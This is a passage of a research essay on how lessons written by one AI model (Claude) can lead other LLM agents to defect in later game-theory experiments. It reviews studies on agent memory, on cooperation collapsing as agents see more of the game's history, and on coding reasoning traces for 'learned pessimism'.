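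Four conventional models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, while the reasoning models contributed between 5.4 and 12.6. One of these, o1-mini, gave 5 tokens or fewer about 69% of the time. But as the reasoning setting of o3-mini went from low to high, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens, though the share of free riders also rose, from 7% to 30%.

The DeepSeek agent in the opening case cited the lessons when it defected, but these experiments suggest it might have defected without them. Although DeepSeek-V3 is not a reasoning model, it cooperated in only 3 of Li and Shirado's 100 prisoner's dilemmas and 23 of their 100 public goods games. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, its cooperation rate never exceeded 25%. Yet it contributed an average of 14.3 tokens in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' repeated game. Even without a lesson, the model can look selfish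 or generous depending on the game and the instructions.

### Separating the explanations

Low cooperation in a long game can come from the lesson or from a tendency to defect that the model already had. Even if the lesson is responsible, the agent may never have used the game's length to decide whether to cooperate. Testing each agent in a short and a long game, with the lesson and with a neutral text, would help distinguish these cases. The games should be chosen so that cooperation is worthwhile only in the long one. With Madmoun and Lahlou's two-player payoffs, for example, the short game could last one round and the long one could continue after each round with probability 0.9.

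| Agent | Neutral text, short game | Neutral text, long game | Lesson, short game | Lesson, long game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects regardless | Low cooperation | Low | Low | Low |
| Ignores the horizon but follows the lesson | High | High | Low | Low |
| Applies the lesson too broadly | Low | High | Low | Low |
| Applies the lesson only where it holds | Low | High | Low | High |

Three of the four agents look identical in the last column. The neutral text lets us identify the agent that defects regardless, because that agent cooperates no more often in the long game without the lesson than with it. The short game then shows whether the game's length affected an agent's choice before it read the lesson. If an agent doesn't use information about the game's length, reminding it how long the game lasts is unlikely to help.

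Madmoun and Lahlou's experiment covers part of this design. The groups with neutral lessons did contribute, so a general tendency to defect can't explain the low payoffs after the full curriculum. But the experiment included no short version of the target game, so the results don't show whether the horizon affected these agents' choices without a lesson. We can also infer little about DeepSeek-V3 alone from the group averages. To judge the opening case, we would need to know how often DeepSeek-V3 contributes nothing in the first round of the target game after reading a neutral lesson.

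## How does a correct lesson come to be applied where it is false?

DeepSeek-V3 sometimes defects without any lesson, so the agent's choice in the opening case is weak evidence by itself that Claude's lessons influenced it. The agent's reasoning is better evidence, because parts of it match those lessons word for word.

### From the lesson to the decision

Madmoun and Lahlou asked Claude for principles for future games and for specific strategies that had worked or failed, with an explanation of why. They wanted advice detailed enough to act on, and preferred "cooperate for first 2 rounds then match opponent" to "cooperation is good". They told Claude that it was writing for a curriculum but did not describe the next game, so its advice could not account for the players soon being able to punish one another.

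The instructions included three sample lessons, none of which included the game's length as a condition. According to one, silent cooperation that works between two players will "fail at scale", so larger groups need explicit signals. This sample may have led Claude to expect trouble in groups of four. Claude wrote in its lesson from the four-player game that "the multiplayer setting amplifies the prisoner's dilemma".

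The table compares the three printed lessons with the reasoning of the DeepSeek agent that defected in the target game.

| Text | Conditions | Reason | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player prisoner's dilemma lesson | "ultra-short games (3 rounds)" | "to avoid being the sole cooperator" | "defect from round 1", or else cooperate unconditionally |
| Four-player prisoner's dilemma lesson | "4-player ultra-short games (3 rounds)" | Three rounds leave no time to coordinate punishment | "preemptive defection from round 1 is the dominant strategy" |
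| Public goods lesson | Six rounds, "without punishment mechanisms or communication" | Cooperation collapses once anyone defects | "immediate defection is optimal" |
| DeepSeek agent's reasoning | None in the printed excerpt | "to avoid being the sole cooperator" | "preemptive defection from Round 1 is the dominant strategy" |

The agent's conclusion combines the advice from the four-player lesson with a reason from the two-player lesson. Apart from the opening "Therefore", every word of it comes from one of those two lessons. The agent also called the four-player game "NPlayerIteratedPrisonersDilemma", which looks like a label from the experiment's software. The agent probably copied this name from a lesson too, because Claude had to begin each lesson with the name of the game.

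Such a close match suggests that the agent copied the advice instead of working out its best choice from the new rules. A fresh calculation would probably have included the ten rounds or the losses from being punished. Neither appears in the excerpt, although the excerpt omits part of the reasoning. The printed lessons come from the first trial, and Madmoun and Lahlou do not say which trial produced the trace. If the trace came from a different trial, Claude must have used the same phrases again.

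Claude's language also grew more confident from one lesson to the next. In the first, Claude wrote that cooperating until the last round "appears to be" the dominant strategy. In the second, it wrote that the result "suggests" that immediate defection is dominant, and in the third, that the collapse of cooperation "confirms" that immediate defection is optimal.

Claude was right that backward induction leads to defection throughout a three-round game, but the games it summarised did not show that defecting early earned more. In the four-player game, everyone cooperated in round 1 and defected in round 3. If they also all cooperated in round 2, each earned 9 + 9 + 3 = 21 points. If they had all defected from the start, each would have earned 9. A single player who defected in round 1 would have earned 15 points in that round, but if the others had then stopped cooperating, their total would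 have been 15 + 3 + 3 = 21, the same as if everyone had cooperated until round 3. Under the slightly different payoffs in the agents' prompts, the early defector would have finished one point worse off.

### Three explanations and how to test them

Claude may have stated the rule too broadly. If so, even a careful reader could make the same mistake, and a narrower rule would prevent it.

Alternatively, the agent may have ignored conditions that Claude did state. If so, adding more conditions would help little, because the agent would follow the recommendation and ignore them too.

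The agent may also have treated the lesson as evidence about its co-players. An account of games where cooperation broke down could lead it to expect defection again, even if it understood that the new game had different rules.

Three changes to the experiment would help separate these explanations. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the agent's cooperation.

| Change | Lesson too broad | Conditions ignored | Lesson used to predict co-players |
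|---|---|---|---|
| State clearly that the advice does not apply to games with punishment | Recovers | Stays low | Stays low |
| Remove the advice but keep the account of how people played | Recovers | Recovers | Stays low |
| Tell the agent that its co-players are new and have read no lessons | Stays low | Stays low | Recovers |

Madmoun and Lahlou did not make these changes. Their neutral lessons left out both the advice and the account of earlier play at once, so the higher payoffs in those groups fit all three explanations, and more than one could be true. The remaining evidence comes from the printed texts and from agents that learn from experience in other tasks.

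### When the writer drops the conditions

Claude kept the main conditions in all three printed lessons. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents that write lessons for themselves often do worse at this. The agents learned only from failed attempts at tasks such as simulated housework, customer service and online shopping. Annotators then compared what the agents had stored with records of the attempts.

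| Error in what the agent stored | Share of reviewed updates |
|---|---|
| Treating something that contributed to the failure as a success | 20–44% |
| Giving the wrong cause of the failure | 25–53% |
| Dropping a condition or overstating certainty | 20–35% |
| Giving advice that could cause further failures | 23–43% |

The ranges cover 11 combinations of model, learning method and task, and one update could contain several errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol generally made fewer errors than Qwen3.5-27B but still dropped conditions or overstated certainty in 20–26% of updates.

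One shopping agent got an error when it tried to start a new search from a page of results. It correctly worked out that it had to click "Back to Search" before searching again. But it stored a rule that it must click this button whenever it was on a results page, with the scope "Always", so an agent that obeyed the rule could never open a product.

Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, measured the harm that broad lessons do. In an exploratory study, an agent wrote a lesson after each task, and they compared its scores with and without that lesson in its memory. For each group of test tasks, they calculated

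average of (score with the lesson − score without it).

A negative result meant the lesson did harm. The four groups of tasks were small variations of the original task, tasks with the same underlying pattern, tasks that looked similar but called for different behaviour, and tasks the agent had already solved.

Many lessons that raised scores on tasks with the same pattern lowered them on tasks that only looked similar. For a lesson from the short public goods game, the ten-round game with punishment would be one of these similar-looking tasks. Lessons without clear conditions did more harm than specific ones and hurt performance on tasks the agent could already do. Errors built up as the agent stored more lessons, even when it kept only those that had improved its score on the original task.

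Tang and colleagues then added an explicit condition for use to each of several lessons that were both useful and harmful. Many of the narrower versions kept their benefits and did less harm. This supports the idea that breadth causes some of the damage, because the rewriting was aimed only at scope. But they wrote the conditions after looking at the failures and tested them on the same tasks, so the repairs might work less well on new tasks. They later used these findings to build a method for screening lessons.

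The repairs also suggest that agents can respect a condition if its wording makes clear when to use the advice. Claude's phrase "ultra-short games (3 rounds)" was less clear because an agent could read it as either a limit on the advice or a note of where the advice came from.

### When the reader ignores the conditions

The DeepSeek agent could have noticed that the lessons did not match the new rules. Agents in other settings have also followed stored material that did not suit their current task.

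Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe one such tendency in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. When a new task closely resembles one in an agent's memory, the agent's answer tends to resemble the stored answer, a pattern they call experience-following. They studied agents that queried medical records, planned a car's path and identified network attacks. Most of their tests used GPT-4o-mini, but they found the same pattern in DeepSeek-V3, the model in the opening case.

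Whether this tendency helps depends on what the memory contains. The driving agent succeeded in 41% of cases with a small, fixed set of examples. When it also stored only those of its own answers that passed a check against the known solution, it succeeded in 51%. When it stored every answer, it succeeded in 32%, because it copied its earlier mistakes and then stored the copies.

These agents looked up the most similar records, whereas Madmoun and Lahlou's program gave agents every lesson from the earlier stages. But the target game's prompt described the players, tokens and common pot in nearly the same words as the prompt for the public goods game before it, and the main new rule was the punishment stage. Experience-following would make an agent likely to reuse the old answer when two games are this similar.

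Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested more directly what happens when stored experience no longer fits in *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*. Their agents attempted 134 simulated household tasks, some with records of earlier successes in their prompts. Some commands in those records were in an older format that no longer worked. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed using a smaller and a larger version of Qwen2.5.

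| Records in the prompt | 14 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 87.3% |
| Full records | 20.1% | 69.4% |
| Records cut to about an eighth of their length | 23.1% | 80.6% |
| Full records with 19 of 877 lines put into the current format | 82.1% | 88.1% |

The smaller model could do most of the tasks unaided, but it failed most of them when it was given records of successful attempts that used outdated commands. Shortening the records hardly helped, but after a few lines were corrected, the model did better than it had unaided. The mismatch hurt the larger model less, and shorter records helped it more. A command format is simpler than the conditions of a strategic argument, but the experiment shows that a small mismatch can outweigh much otherwise useful experience.

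Written advice can have a similar effect. In one case that Zhao and colleagues traced, an agent that had failed to help a customer with a phone stored a rule to stop troubleshooting and transfer the customer to a human after three failed explanations of the same setting. A later agent was about to guide another customer through a simple step, but cited the rule and transferred the call instead, leaving six required actions undone. Another agent confused its customer by presenting the internal names of diagnostic tools as menu options, then took the confusion as a reason to apply the rule. Zhao and colleagues did not rerun these calls without the stored rule, so both agents might have failed anyway.

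However, agents sometimes notice a lesson's conditions. In Madmoun and Lahlou's direct-precursor condition, another DeepSeek agent wanted to punish a player who had contributed 10 tokens when the others had given 12 to 15. It cited earlier lessons and wrote that "immediate punishment mechanisms are crucial to sustain cooperation". If its lesson resembled the printed one, Claude had given the lack of punishment as a reason to defect. The agent seems to have noticed that punishment was now possible and concluded that it had to punish. This supports the suspicion that the lessons lowered payoffs by encouraging punishment as well as by discouraging contributions.

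### When the reader uses the lesson to predict others

The agent in the opening case wrote that it was "rational to assume that mutual defection will dominate" before it concluded that it should defect. This was a prediction about the other players, so it fits the third explanation better than it fits simple copying.

Such a prediction could be sensible because the same group had played the preparatory games, and its earlier behaviour was evidence about what it might do next. The prompts did not explain this, but an agent could reasonably guess that the new players would resemble the old ones.

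The agent gave more weight to the lesson from the four-player game, but that lesson did not support its prediction. Claude had reported "initial full cooperation" in that game, followed by a breakdown in the third and last round. From that record, the agent should have expected a ten-round game to start with cooperation and shift to defection near the end. The public goods lesson, in which cooperation collapsed rapidly, gave better grounds for pessimism.

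The agent therefore seems to have read Claude's advice that players should defect early as a prediction that they would. This is a different error from misjudging the game's length. A plain record of how the players opened their earlier games might correct it, but reminding the agent that the new game lasts ten rounds might not.

Even a correct forecast would not have determined whether the agent should contribute. Free riding is the dominant strategy in a single round without punishment, so a forecast matters only if players can respond to one another. In that case, the forecast affects whether the agent expects others to repay its contributions or punish it for free riding. The printed excerpt mentions neither possibility.

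### When lessons help on new tasks

A lesson can also fail on new tasks because it is too narrow. Zhao and colleagues gave agents only stored experience that people had checked and found correct. The agents did somewhat better when they retried the original tasks, but on new tasks they ended up no better than agents without stored experience in four of the five set-ups. The correct lessons often depended on particular steps in the original task.

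More elaborate forms of memory have a mixed record too. In *XferAgent*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared their own memory system with five existing ones on 301 problems from GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use. An agent using GPT-5.6 Luna solved 145 problems without memory, between 126 and 143 with the existing systems, and 157 with the new one. None of the existing systems helped, but the smallest shortfall was only two problems, so the results do not show that all five were harmful. On simulated household tasks with another model, three of the same five systems did better than no memory, one made no difference and one did worse.

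Some lessons carry over well between different kinds of work. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents memories only from other coding tests. Across six tests, GPT-5-mini's average success rate rose from 52.3% to 56.0%. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 2.6 percentage points and Qwen3-Coder 1.8.

General insights helped more than records of the exact commands an agent had used. Among the insights, those that contained the least detail about the original task had a success rate of 53.4% on three of the tests, slightly higher than the 52.3% for the most specific ones. This seems to contradict Tang and colleagues' finding that broad lessons did more harm.

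The likely reason is that the useful coding lessons were mostly about working habits, such as inspecting the files first and testing a change before submitting it. Only 5.5% of the benefit came from reusing a method for a particular kind of problem. Testing a change is good practice in almost any program, so a lesson can recommend it without stating conditions. But whether to defect depends on the horizon, the other players and the chance of punishment, and advice that leaves these out is much more likely to be wrong. Kim and colleagues also found that some memories looked relevant but misled the agent on tasks with different requirements.

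Whether a lesson comes from a success or a failure may also matter. Zhao and colleagues found that agents improved more on new tasks when they learned from successful attempts than when they learned from failures, even if the agents that learned from failures received official feedback on what had gone wrong. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the successes came from tasks that the model had solved three times and the failures from tasks that it had failed three times. But an agent that succeeds has found at least one approach that works, whereas after a failure it still has to guess what would have worked.

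Claude had to make the same kind of guess when it recommended defecting from round 1, which nobody in the first-trial prisoner's dilemmas had tried. A summary that described the early cooperation as a success and the last round as the part to change would have fitted the evidence better.

Older research gives little reason to think that language models are generally quick to become pessimistic. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters*, had the early model Claude-1.2 choose repeatedly between slot machines that paid either 50 cents or nothing. They described its learning with the formula

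new expectation = old expectation + α × (reward − old expectation),

where α measures how strongly the model responds to a surprise. The value that best fitted its choices was 0.86 after a better result than expected and 0.08 after a worse one. If the model expected 25 cents, a win would raise its expectation to 46.5 cents, but a loss would lower it only to 23. Seven other models also responded unequally to good and bad results.

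An agent that learned from its own play with this bias towards good news would be slow to give up on cooperation after a few bad rounds. But the bias disappeared when the prompt described the choices as someone else's. The agents in the target game were closer to that situation, because they had no record of their own choices in the earlier games and knew about those games only from Claude's account.

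## What keeps agents defecting once play has begun?

From the second round of a game onward, an agent can see and respond to what the players have done so far, as well as to its lessons. The players' earlier moves may sustain defection that a lesson started.

A lesson would lead one agent to defect early, and the other players would defect in response. The agents' next prompts would then show mostly defections. Every agent, including those that never read the lesson, could cite that record as a reason to defect again.

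Suppose an agent that has read such a lesson plays a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against a partner using grim trigger. The agent defects in round 1 while the partner cooperates, and the partner defects from then on. By round 10, the record shows one cooperative move by the partner and eight defections. A partner who always defects would have produced nine defections, so the two records look almost the same. Yet the grim-trigger partner would have cooperated in all nine rounds if the agent had too. The record is accurate, but the eight defections in it were responses to the agent's own first move.

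No study seems to have traced this loop from lesson to record and back. Madmoun and Lahlou's results are consistent with it, because the gap in contributions between the control and full-curriculum groups widened during the game. But punishment could also have widened the gap, and the published averages don't show how each agent responded to previous rounds. The evidence is much better for the later part of the loop, in which a record of defection leads to more defection.

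### More visible rounds, less cooperation

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is named for its finding that agents can cooperate less when their prompts show more past rounds. The study tested seven open models in four games: a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a traveler's dilemma and a trust game. In this version of the trust game, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate, and each gets 10 points if both do and 4 if neither does.

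Copies of the same model played one another for up to 500 rounds. Every prompt included a 99% chance of another round and an instruction to maximise total long-run payoff. Agents could see between 0 and 80 past rounds, depending on the version, and each version ran three times. With these payoffs, a threat of permanent defection can sustain cooperation in all four games if the chance of another round is at least 62.5%. A short horizon therefore can't explain a fall in cooperation.

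In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, agents cooperated less as they saw more history. Cooperation in these 18 fell by 3 to 85 percentage points between 2 and 80 visible rounds, with a median fall of about 39. The table shows cooperation rates for some of the combinations.

| Model and game | No visible rounds | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4% | 92.1% | 23.4% | 20.6% |
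| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 0.0% | 75.4% | 23.1% | 4.0% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B, public goods | 3.8% | 82.6% | 63.1% | 45.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B, trust game | 1.4% | 51.2% | 31.8% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 0.2% | 50.8% | 32.8% | 6.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 2.9% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |

Seeing a few past rounds helped agents cooperate, because agents that see none can't respond to what others did. Where longer records lowered cooperation, cooperation usually peaked when agents could see five rounds or fewer. Longer records also lowered the agents' own payoffs. In the trust game, Gemma's average payoff fell from 8.6 points a round when it could see 2 past rounds to 5.2 when it could see 80.

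The effect depended heavily on the game. It appeared in only two of the seven models in the prisoner's dilemma, but in five in the public goods game, five in the traveler's dilemma, and six in the trust game. Llama-3.3-70B, which Madmoun and Lahlou also used, contributed almost every time in the public goods game when it could see at least one past round. Its own play never produced a record full of defections, so this result doesn't show how it would respond to one.

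Liu and colleagues suggest that an occasional defection provokes retaliation, and that both then stay in the prompt for many rounds. With only two visible rounds, both soon drop out of the prompt. The variation between runs fits this explanation. Llama-4-Scout's cooperation rate in the public goods game had a standard deviation of 0.2 points with 2 visible rounds and 24 with 80, which may mean that early chance defections matter more when they stay visible. Each version had only three runs, though, so the individual percentages are imprecise.

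Some agents also adopted rules that made it almost impossible to return to cooperation. In the public goods game, a GPT-OSS-20B agent that could see 20 rounds decided to contribute again only if both others did so together. If all three copies follow that rule, none can be the first to contribute. A Gemma agent in round 256 of a trust game planned to keep "mirroring" a partner that always defected. The partner was a copy of the same model and may have been mirroring it in return.

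### Replacing the record

Longer records also make prompts longer, which could distract a model regardless of what the records contain. To test this, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in the trust-game prompt but replaced all except the latest two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. The table compares the resulting cooperation rates with those of agents that saw 80 real rounds or just two.

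| Model | 80 real rounds | 2 real rounds | 78 invented rounds and 2 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5% | 51.2% | 84.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4% | 28.7% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9% | 50.8% | 97.4% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2.2% | 45.0% | 87.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8% | 37.8% | 45.4% |

Cooperation recovered even though the number of rounds in the prompt stayed the same, so length alone can't explain the collapse. The recovery was small for Mistral, which had lost little cooperation. It also shrank as the prompt included more real rounds, and with 40 of them cooperation fell back to about 11% for Gemma and 12% for Llama-4-Scout.

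All five models also cooperated more with the invented record than with two real rounds alone, so the invented rounds gave the agents a reason to cooperate as well as removing discouraging evidence. The real rounds that followed would then have contained more cooperation too. The same loop can apparently sustain cooperation once the record shows enough of it. Filling the 78 rounds with neutral text would show how much of the recovery came from hiding the defections.

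A similar test used the traveler's dilemma. The invented rounds showed either only the highest claims or a mix of the highest and lowest, in roughly the same proportions as the agents' real play. With two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B chose the highest claim 42% of the time after the cooperative record but only 3% after the mixed one. For Mistral, the rates were 52% and 29%. Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout chose the highest claim almost every time after either record, so some models can keep cooperating after reading about defections.

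None of these tests shows how the agents used the record. An agent may treat past defections as evidence about its partner, or it may repeat the action that appears most often. Models sometimes repeat what they read even when it failed. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) describes an experiment by Gumaan in which feedback on failed attempts did six small models more harm than good, mostly because of the wording of the failed attempt. The invented trust-game rounds showed both players cooperating, so either could be right. A record in which only the partner had cooperated would help distinguish the two explanations.

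### Pairing long and short memories

When both players have long memories, it's hard to tell whether an agent defects because of its own memory or because of its partner's behaviour. Liu and colleagues therefore paired an agent that could see 2 rounds of the trust game with a copy of the same model that could see 80.

| Model | Agent seeing 2 rounds | Agent seeing 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 38.0% | 17.7% |
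| GPT-OSS-20B | 22.3% | 5.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.2% | 12.9% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 32.3% | 4.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.7% | 30.5% |

In every pair, the agent with the longer memory cooperated less. For every model except Mistral, the short-memory agent also cooperated less with a long-memory partner than with another short-memory agent, which suggests that one player's long memory can affect both. The comparison isn't perfect, because the short-memory agent was always player 1 and the payoffs differed between the two roles.

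The public goods game treated all players alike, but its results were less consistent. Among GPT-OSS-20B agents, average contributions fell from 47% when all three had short memories to 28% when one had a long memory and 16% when two did. Llama-4-Scout groups contributed 83%, 89% and 90% in the same three cases. Long memories therefore did not spread distrust in those groups.

Forgetting past defections can also leave an agent worse off. In GPT-OSS-20B groups with two long-memory agents, the short-memory agent contributed 38% of the time and the others 5%. Given the game's payoffs, the short-memory agent must have earned about 0.86 points a round and each of the others about 1.19. It would have earned at least 1 point a round by never contributing. Its contributions kept the chance of cooperation open, but its partners rarely responded.

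### Removing the written reasoning

Liu and colleagues also repeated the games with agents that gave an action without writing out their reasoning. The difference was most striking for Llama-3.3-70B in the trust game with 80 visible rounds, where it cooperated 100% of the time without written reasoning and 6.9% with it.

Reasoning lowered this model's cooperation more in that game than in any other, so the result isn't typical. With 80 rounds visible, cooperation was higher without reasoning in 17 of the 28 combinations, lower in 4 and the same in 7. Longer records lowered cooperation in 18 combinations, and in 14 of those the fall from 2 to 80 rounds was smaller without reasoning. But in two of those 14, Gemma barely cooperated even with a short record, so its cooperation could not fall much further.

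In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation fell by 71.5 points whether or not the reasoning was removed. The GPT-OSS models are reasoning models, so they may still have reasoned before answering when instructed to give only an action.

Agents that didn't reason could also cooperate erratically. In the traveler's dilemma, Llama-4-Scout chose the highest claim 0.7% of the time when it could see two rounds, 99.3% when it could see three and never when it could see five. It may be that these agents settled on one action early and kept repeating it, while agents that reasoned were more likely to find reasons to retaliate in the record. This seems a better explanation than a stable cooperative instinct that reasoning overrides. Madmoun and Lahlou's agents had to write out their reasoning, so a bad record may have affected them more than it would have affected agents that answered directly.

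### How training changes the response to history

*CoopShift*, which Jiayuan Liu also led, examined at which stage of training the memory curse becomes stronger. Copies of each model played 200 rounds and could see either the last 2 or the last 40. The table shows how cooperation changed when models could see 40 rounds instead of 2, averaged over the six games with two possible actions. The 95% intervals treat the seven model families as a sample.

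| | Change in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Base models, trained only on text | −1.2 | −4.8 to +2.5 |
| After supervised fine-tuning (on examples of good answers) | −8.1 | −13.2 to −3.1 |
| After later training (on preferences or rewards) | −10.9 | −16.9 to −5.0 |
| Extra fall from base to fine-tuned | −6.9 | −13.7 to −0.2 |
| Extra fall from fine-tuned to later training | −2.8 | −6.9 to +1.2 |

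Judging by the intervals, longer records almost certainly lowered average cooperation in the fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning also seems to have strengthened this effect, although the true increase could be close to zero. There is no clear evidence that preference or reward training strengthened it further. The extra fall in cooperation across both stages of training is 9.8 points (interval 2.9 to 16.7).

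The average combines very different results from different model families. In SmolLM2, the longer record made no difference to the base model's cooperation but lowered it by 16 points after fine-tuning and by 18 after later training. In InternLM2, the effect shrank with training, from a fall of 7.6 points in the base model to falls of 2 to 3 points afterwards.

A record of defections may have little effect on a base model because the model hardly responds to its prompt, rather than because it is resilient. With 40 visible rounds, the SmolLM2 base model cooperated almost 100% of the time in several games, whatever the payoffs. The fine-tuned models reduced their cooperation more as cooperating meant giving up more of their payoff, so training may have made them more responsive to their situation in general. If so, they would also respond more to the record, and would be more likely to defect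 when it is full of defections.

In these games, each model's own choices helped create the record it later read. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem in their second test by using the same saved public goods records for every model. When the prompt said that play would probably continue, showing the records lowered contributions by 16 points in the fine-tuned models (interval −28 to −5) and by 22 in those with later training (−34 to −10). When the prompt said the round was the last, the effects varied too much between families to be clear. Hiding the records also shortened the prompt, so this test, unlike the one with invented records, doesn't separate the effect of the records' content from that of prompt length.

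### Why corrective evidence may never arrive

An agent could stop defecting if it learned that its partners would cooperate if it cooperated too. But an agent that always defects doesn't see how they would respond to cooperation.

In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) call the general problem the hot stove effect. Learners tend to repeat actions that worked and avoid those that didn't. A learner who overrates an action tries it again and discovers the mistake, but one who underrates it stops trying it, so the mistake remains. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell later extended the theory to learners who choose the less promising action less often without giving it up entirely.

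Early bad luck can leave an agent with a lasting error if it can find out whether partners reciprocate only by cooperating. Suppose 40% of partners would reciprocate, and the agent gives up for good if its first three partners all exploit it. The chance of this is 0.6³, or roughly 22%, and the agent then can't discover that some later partners would have reciprocated. An agent with lucky early partners keeps cooperating, so it usually soon learns that many partners don't reciprocate and corrects its estimate.

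*Why So Cynical?* (Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2010) found evidence of this in people. Participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one with money in a game. Some learned how a stranger had chosen to act only when they trusted that stranger, while others learned this every time. According to Jeremy Dean's summary, *The Trust Gap*, 120 people judged 56 strangers and could give each one €7.50 in the hope of getting €15 back. Participants thought that 52% of the strangers would share the money, but 80% would. Those who received feedback on every stranger raised their estimate to 71% and trusted about 70% of the time.

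In that game, a person who withheld trust learned nothing about the stranger. Agents in a prisoner's dilemma choose at the same time, so even a defector sees whether its partner opened with cooperation. In Madmoun and Lahlou's target game, a free rider could also see what the other three contributed, so it would have had evidence that others would cooperate if some of them contributed. But if all four followed the advice to defect, none would have seen such evidence.

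A pessimist can also change how others behave. In a week-long diary study, *Victims, Perpetrators, or Both* (2020) found that disrespectful treatment made people more cynical, and that cynical people treated others with disrespect and received more of it in return. The strangers in Fetchenhauer and Dunning's videos could not react to the people judging them, so full feedback was enough to reveal how trustworthy they were. If co-players have already started to retaliate, an agent may have to cooperate for several rounds before it sees any change.

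Denrell and March show that slower learning or less reliable recall makes people and organisations more willing to retry a rejected option, but also more likely to persist with options that really are bad. The agents that could see only two rounds faced the same trade-off. They returned to cooperation more readily but could lose points to partners who kept defecting.

### A record is different from a lesson

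The agents' records in the memory experiments came from the game they were still playing, with the same partners and rules, so past defections were relevant evidence about what would happen next. This differs from learned pessimism, in which the advice comes from another game whose conditions no longer hold.

The memory experiments also had far more rounds than Madmoun and Lahlou's target game, where agents could have seen at most nine earlier rounds. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma had already fallen to 36% with five visible rounds, so even a short record can reduce cooperation. But that figure is an average over a much longer game, so it doesn't show how quickly cooperation falls.

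Researchers could test whether the record of play can sustain a lesson's effect by removing the lesson from every prompt after the third round of the target game. If contributions recovered, the lesson must have been keeping them low. If they stayed low, researchers could rerun the remaining rounds with a cooperative record in place of the real one. If contributions then recovered, that would suggest the recorded defections had been enough to keep the agents from contributing.

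If a group defects on the advice of one lesson, the record of its play could also become the evidence for a new lesson. The new lesson would be correct that cooperation had failed, but it might leave out that the players had read advice to defect.

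## How can learned pessimism be detected in reasoning traces?

A record of play shows that agents defected, but not why. An agent that trusts an outdated lesson can make the same moves as one with good reason to expect defection. But their reasoning traces may differ. Madmoun and Lahlou relied on traces to identify learned pessimism and to estimate how common it was.

### Signs of learned pessimism

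Three signs, taken together, distinguish learned pessimism from ordinary strategic caution.

| | Learned pessimism | Ordinary caution |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the argument | The agent cites a lesson from an earlier game | The agent argues from the present rules or the present players' moves |
| Timing of the prediction | The agent predicts defection before anyone in this game has defected | The agent predicts defection after seeing some, or because the end is near |
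| Incentives | The agent doesn't work out what the present horizon or punishment rule changes | The agent compares its options under the present rules |

No single sign in a reasoning trace is enough to show learned pessimism. An agent may cite a lesson only to reject it, because the lesson came from three-round games and the new game has ten. It may predict defection in round 1 because it has reasoned backwards from round 10, using the current game's rules rather than a past lesson. Failing to work out the incentives isn't enough either, because many agents that cooperate also don't work them out.

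The second sign is useful only until somebody defects, because after that an agent can cite the defection it has seen. In a public goods game, the people coding the traces also have to decide beforehand how small a contribution counts as defection.

In the opening case, the DeepSeek agent's trace clearly shows the first two signs. The agent begins "Given the lessons from previous stages" and names the four-player prisoner's dilemma. It then writes that it is "rational to assume that mutual defection will dominate", before anyone had moved in round 1. The third sign is probably present too, but the printed excerpt leaves out part of the reasoning.

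Two other traces in their paper look more like ordinary caution. In a scrambled-curriculum trial, a Mixtral agent decided not to punish anyone in round 1 because this "may initiate a cycle of retaliation". It planned to watch the next few rounds for free riding before judging the others. It had read lessons too, but cited none in the printed excerpt.

The second is the Qwen agent in the control group that contributed nothing in round 10. It had no lessons to cite, and it justified its choice by the end of the game and the punishment it had received. It overlooked that the others could still punish it after the round-10 contributions, so a mistake about incentives is not by itself a sign of learned pessimism. The third sign is that the agent doesn't consider the present incentives at all.

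### What the 62% figure measures

To estimate how common learned pessimism was, Madmoun and Lahlou sorted traces into three types of failure, of which learned pessimism was one. The other two were "heuristic over-fitting", which meant applying a simple rule too rigidly, and "generic/role-play", which meant textbook reasoning with little connection to the actual game.

| Label | Full curriculum | Neutral lessons |
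|---|---|---|
| Learned pessimism | 62% | Under 5% |
| Heuristic over-fitting | 18% | 12% |
| Generic/role-play | 20% | 83% |

They also found that references to "inevitable betrayal" almost disappeared when agents read neutral lessons.

Madmoun and Lahlou don't report how many traces they coded, who coded them, what written rules the coders followed or how often two coders agreed. Of these omissions, the number of traces matters least. The 29 full-curriculum trials in their results could have supplied up to 2,320 traces (four agents making two decisions in each of ten rounds). Even if they coded only 50 independent traces, the margin of error on the 62% would be about 13 percentage points, still far too small to explain the gap between the conditions.

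Agreement matters more, because coders have to judge whether an agent is pessimistic or merely careful. Researchers often measure it with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

If two coders each gave the pessimism label to a random 62% of traces, they would still agree on whether to use it about 53% of the time. If they actually agreed 80% of the time, kappa would be only about 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

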